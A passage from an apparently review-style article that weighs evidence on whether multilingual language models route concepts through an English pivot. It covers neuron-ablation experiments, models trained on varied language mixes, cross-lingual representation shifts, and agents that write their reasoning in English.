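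In LLaMA3-8B, an English sentence and its translation normally have much more similar internal vectors than two unrelated sentences do. Switching off the top 1,000 inward neurons, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced this difference in similarity, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. Switching off the inward neurons also made the model worse at answering factual questions. The table covers questions on which the intact model scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

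| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, intact | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without the inward neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue interpret this as evidence that the model needs to move its input into the shared space before it can answer. But they also found that Dutch and Italian are close to English even in the first layers, while Japanese and Korean are far from it. Dutch and Italian should therefore depend least on being moved, yet they lost by far the most. Of all the neurons selected for Dutch or Italian, three-quarters were selected for both. Perhaps the method picked out neurons that matter for many purposes, not only for moving between languages.

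Tezuka and Inoue cannot show whether the shared space is English, because they assume so from the start. Their centre C is the average of the vectors for English sentences and their translations. Repeating the search with Italian in place of English would show whether English is special, and so would testing English after removing the inward neurons for other languages. Neurons that only convert Japanese into English should not be needed for an English question. Tezuka and Inoue report the same general pattern in Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which is evidence that these models have a shared space but does not indicate what kind.

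Cosine similarity is also a risky basis for such a search. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, looked for a pivot among programming languages in three code models. Even randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer, because all the vectors pointed in a similar direction. A neuron that strengthens this common direction would bring almost any sentence closer to almost any centre. Diera and colleagues subtracted the average vector before comparing. They also built artificial pivot spaces to test which language served best as an intermediate step, but caution that a language can do well in this test without the model using it as a pivot.

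### Changing the languages in training

Experiments on finished models cannot show whether training on English caused a shared space to develop. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own models, each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language, which removes a problem with comparing Llama to more multilingual models.

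They extracted features similar to those in the Claude experiment and scored each with LAPE's entropy calculation, but looked for high scores, which mark features that serve many languages. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the share of English.

Harrasse and colleagues then trained a model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. It showed the same rise and fall, peaking in layers 5 and 6. So a model can develop shared features without English or any other dominant language. They call this shared representation a "pivot language", but say it does not belong to any one language.

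Training mostly on English still affected the models. As the share of English increased, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. If they all passed through English, one would expect each to share at least as much with English as with the others. The dominant language also had fewer features that fire on a large share of its tokens, which resembles the low LAPE counts for English. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a default output language needs fewer explicit signals.

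This is strong evidence that sharing can arise without a pivot, but the evidence is limited to small models. The 12-layer models have about 178 million parameters, and the even smaller four-layer ones did not show the pattern. Llama-3.2-1B did show it, but its developers chose its training mix, so that result cannot confirm what happens without English. The experiment also measures when features are active, so it does not show how close they lie to English words in an English-heavy model.

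The released models would allow a direct test of the English exception by finding and ablating each language's neurons in the model trained on each mix. If dominance in training causes the exception, it should be strong in a model trained on 90% English and weak or absent in one trained on 20%. A new model trained on 90% French should then have a French exception.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked the reverse question, whether training on another language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. In some comparisons, both models were trained on the same amount of English, and in others they had the same total amount of training. They ran each comparison both with the same English documents and with different ones.

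Two separately trained models arrange their internal vectors differently even when they have learned the same things. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's vectors into line with the other's. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. For instance, a model that has also learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" nearer to red. To allow for chance, they subtracted the average difference between English-only models trained with different random seeds.

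| What the two models had in common | Median difference beyond chance, same English documents | Median difference beyond chance, different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The difference was positive in all 32 comparisons, though uncertain for some languages. It was close to zero in the token vectors and largest, on average, in the middle layers. This is consistent with English and the second language sharing the middle layers. A fixed English space that other languages use is a weaker explanation, because English concepts moved too.

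This is weak evidence for language-agnostic concepts. Any extra training changes a model's weights, and the English-only controls do not show how much an equal amount of unrelated material would have changed them. A useful control would replace the second language with computer code or with English from an unusual source, such as legal texts. The models were also trained on equal amounts of English and the second language, so the result may not apply to a model trained on 90% English, in which English might change much less.

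### English that the model writes down

All of these experiments concern hidden vectors. A model can also write out its reasoning in English before it answers a question in Hindi, but that does not show what language, if any, its middle layers use. Developers could train a model with language-agnostic concepts to write this way, and a model could write its reasoning in Hindi even if it had an English pivot.

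Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, studied this written English in agents, models that carry out a task as a series of actions. The agents could call tools such as search, calculation and translation, but the calls were recorded, not run. On five existing multilingual tests, they called translation most often. About 99% of the characters in their written reasoning were plain Latin letters and symbols, even for tasks in Hindi, Tamil or Odia.

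To test whether the translation step mattered, they either removed the tool from four models or required them to use it first on every non-English task. They then measured how closely the models' actions on the same task agreed across languages. Short sequences of actions agree more easily than long ones, so they matched the sequences by length in two ways and said they would accept a result only if it had the same sign under both.

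| Model | Non-English runs that normally begin by translating | Change in agreement without the tool | Change in agreement when translation is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 42.8% | +0.002 and +0.006 | +0.011 and +0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.6% | −0.043 and −0.035 | +0.064 and +0.067 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81.3% | −0.051 and +0.012 | +0.024 and +0.015 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.3% | −0.023 and +0.066 | −0.011 and −0.012 |

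They conclude that removing the tool reduces agreement in the three models that translate most. They base this on individual tests, since the predicted drop appeared in four out of six for each model, but only Gemma passes their rule in the overall figures. The evidence that requiring translation helps is stronger. They had predicted that it would help most in models that rarely translated when not required to, and the number of tests on which it helped followed that order.

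Removing the tool does not remove English from the written reasoning, because the models used other tools instead, such as search or summarisation, and could still write in English. When told to reason in the language of the task, Gemma wrote a thought in the right script in 0.79% of the runs where this could be checked, and Sarvam-M did so in 0.08%. The language of the reasoning is clearly hard to change by instruction, but these results don't show what would happen if the models did reason in another language.

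The agents study is therefore evidence for a written English pivot, convincing for Gemma but less so for the other models. It is not evidence about whether the models' hidden concepts are English. Studying the two together requires controlling the written language and measuring the hidden vectors separately. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this. The method starts the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the desired language, and lets the model continue. It then calculates how far the hidden vectors at each layer are from those produced when the model reasons in English about the same questions.
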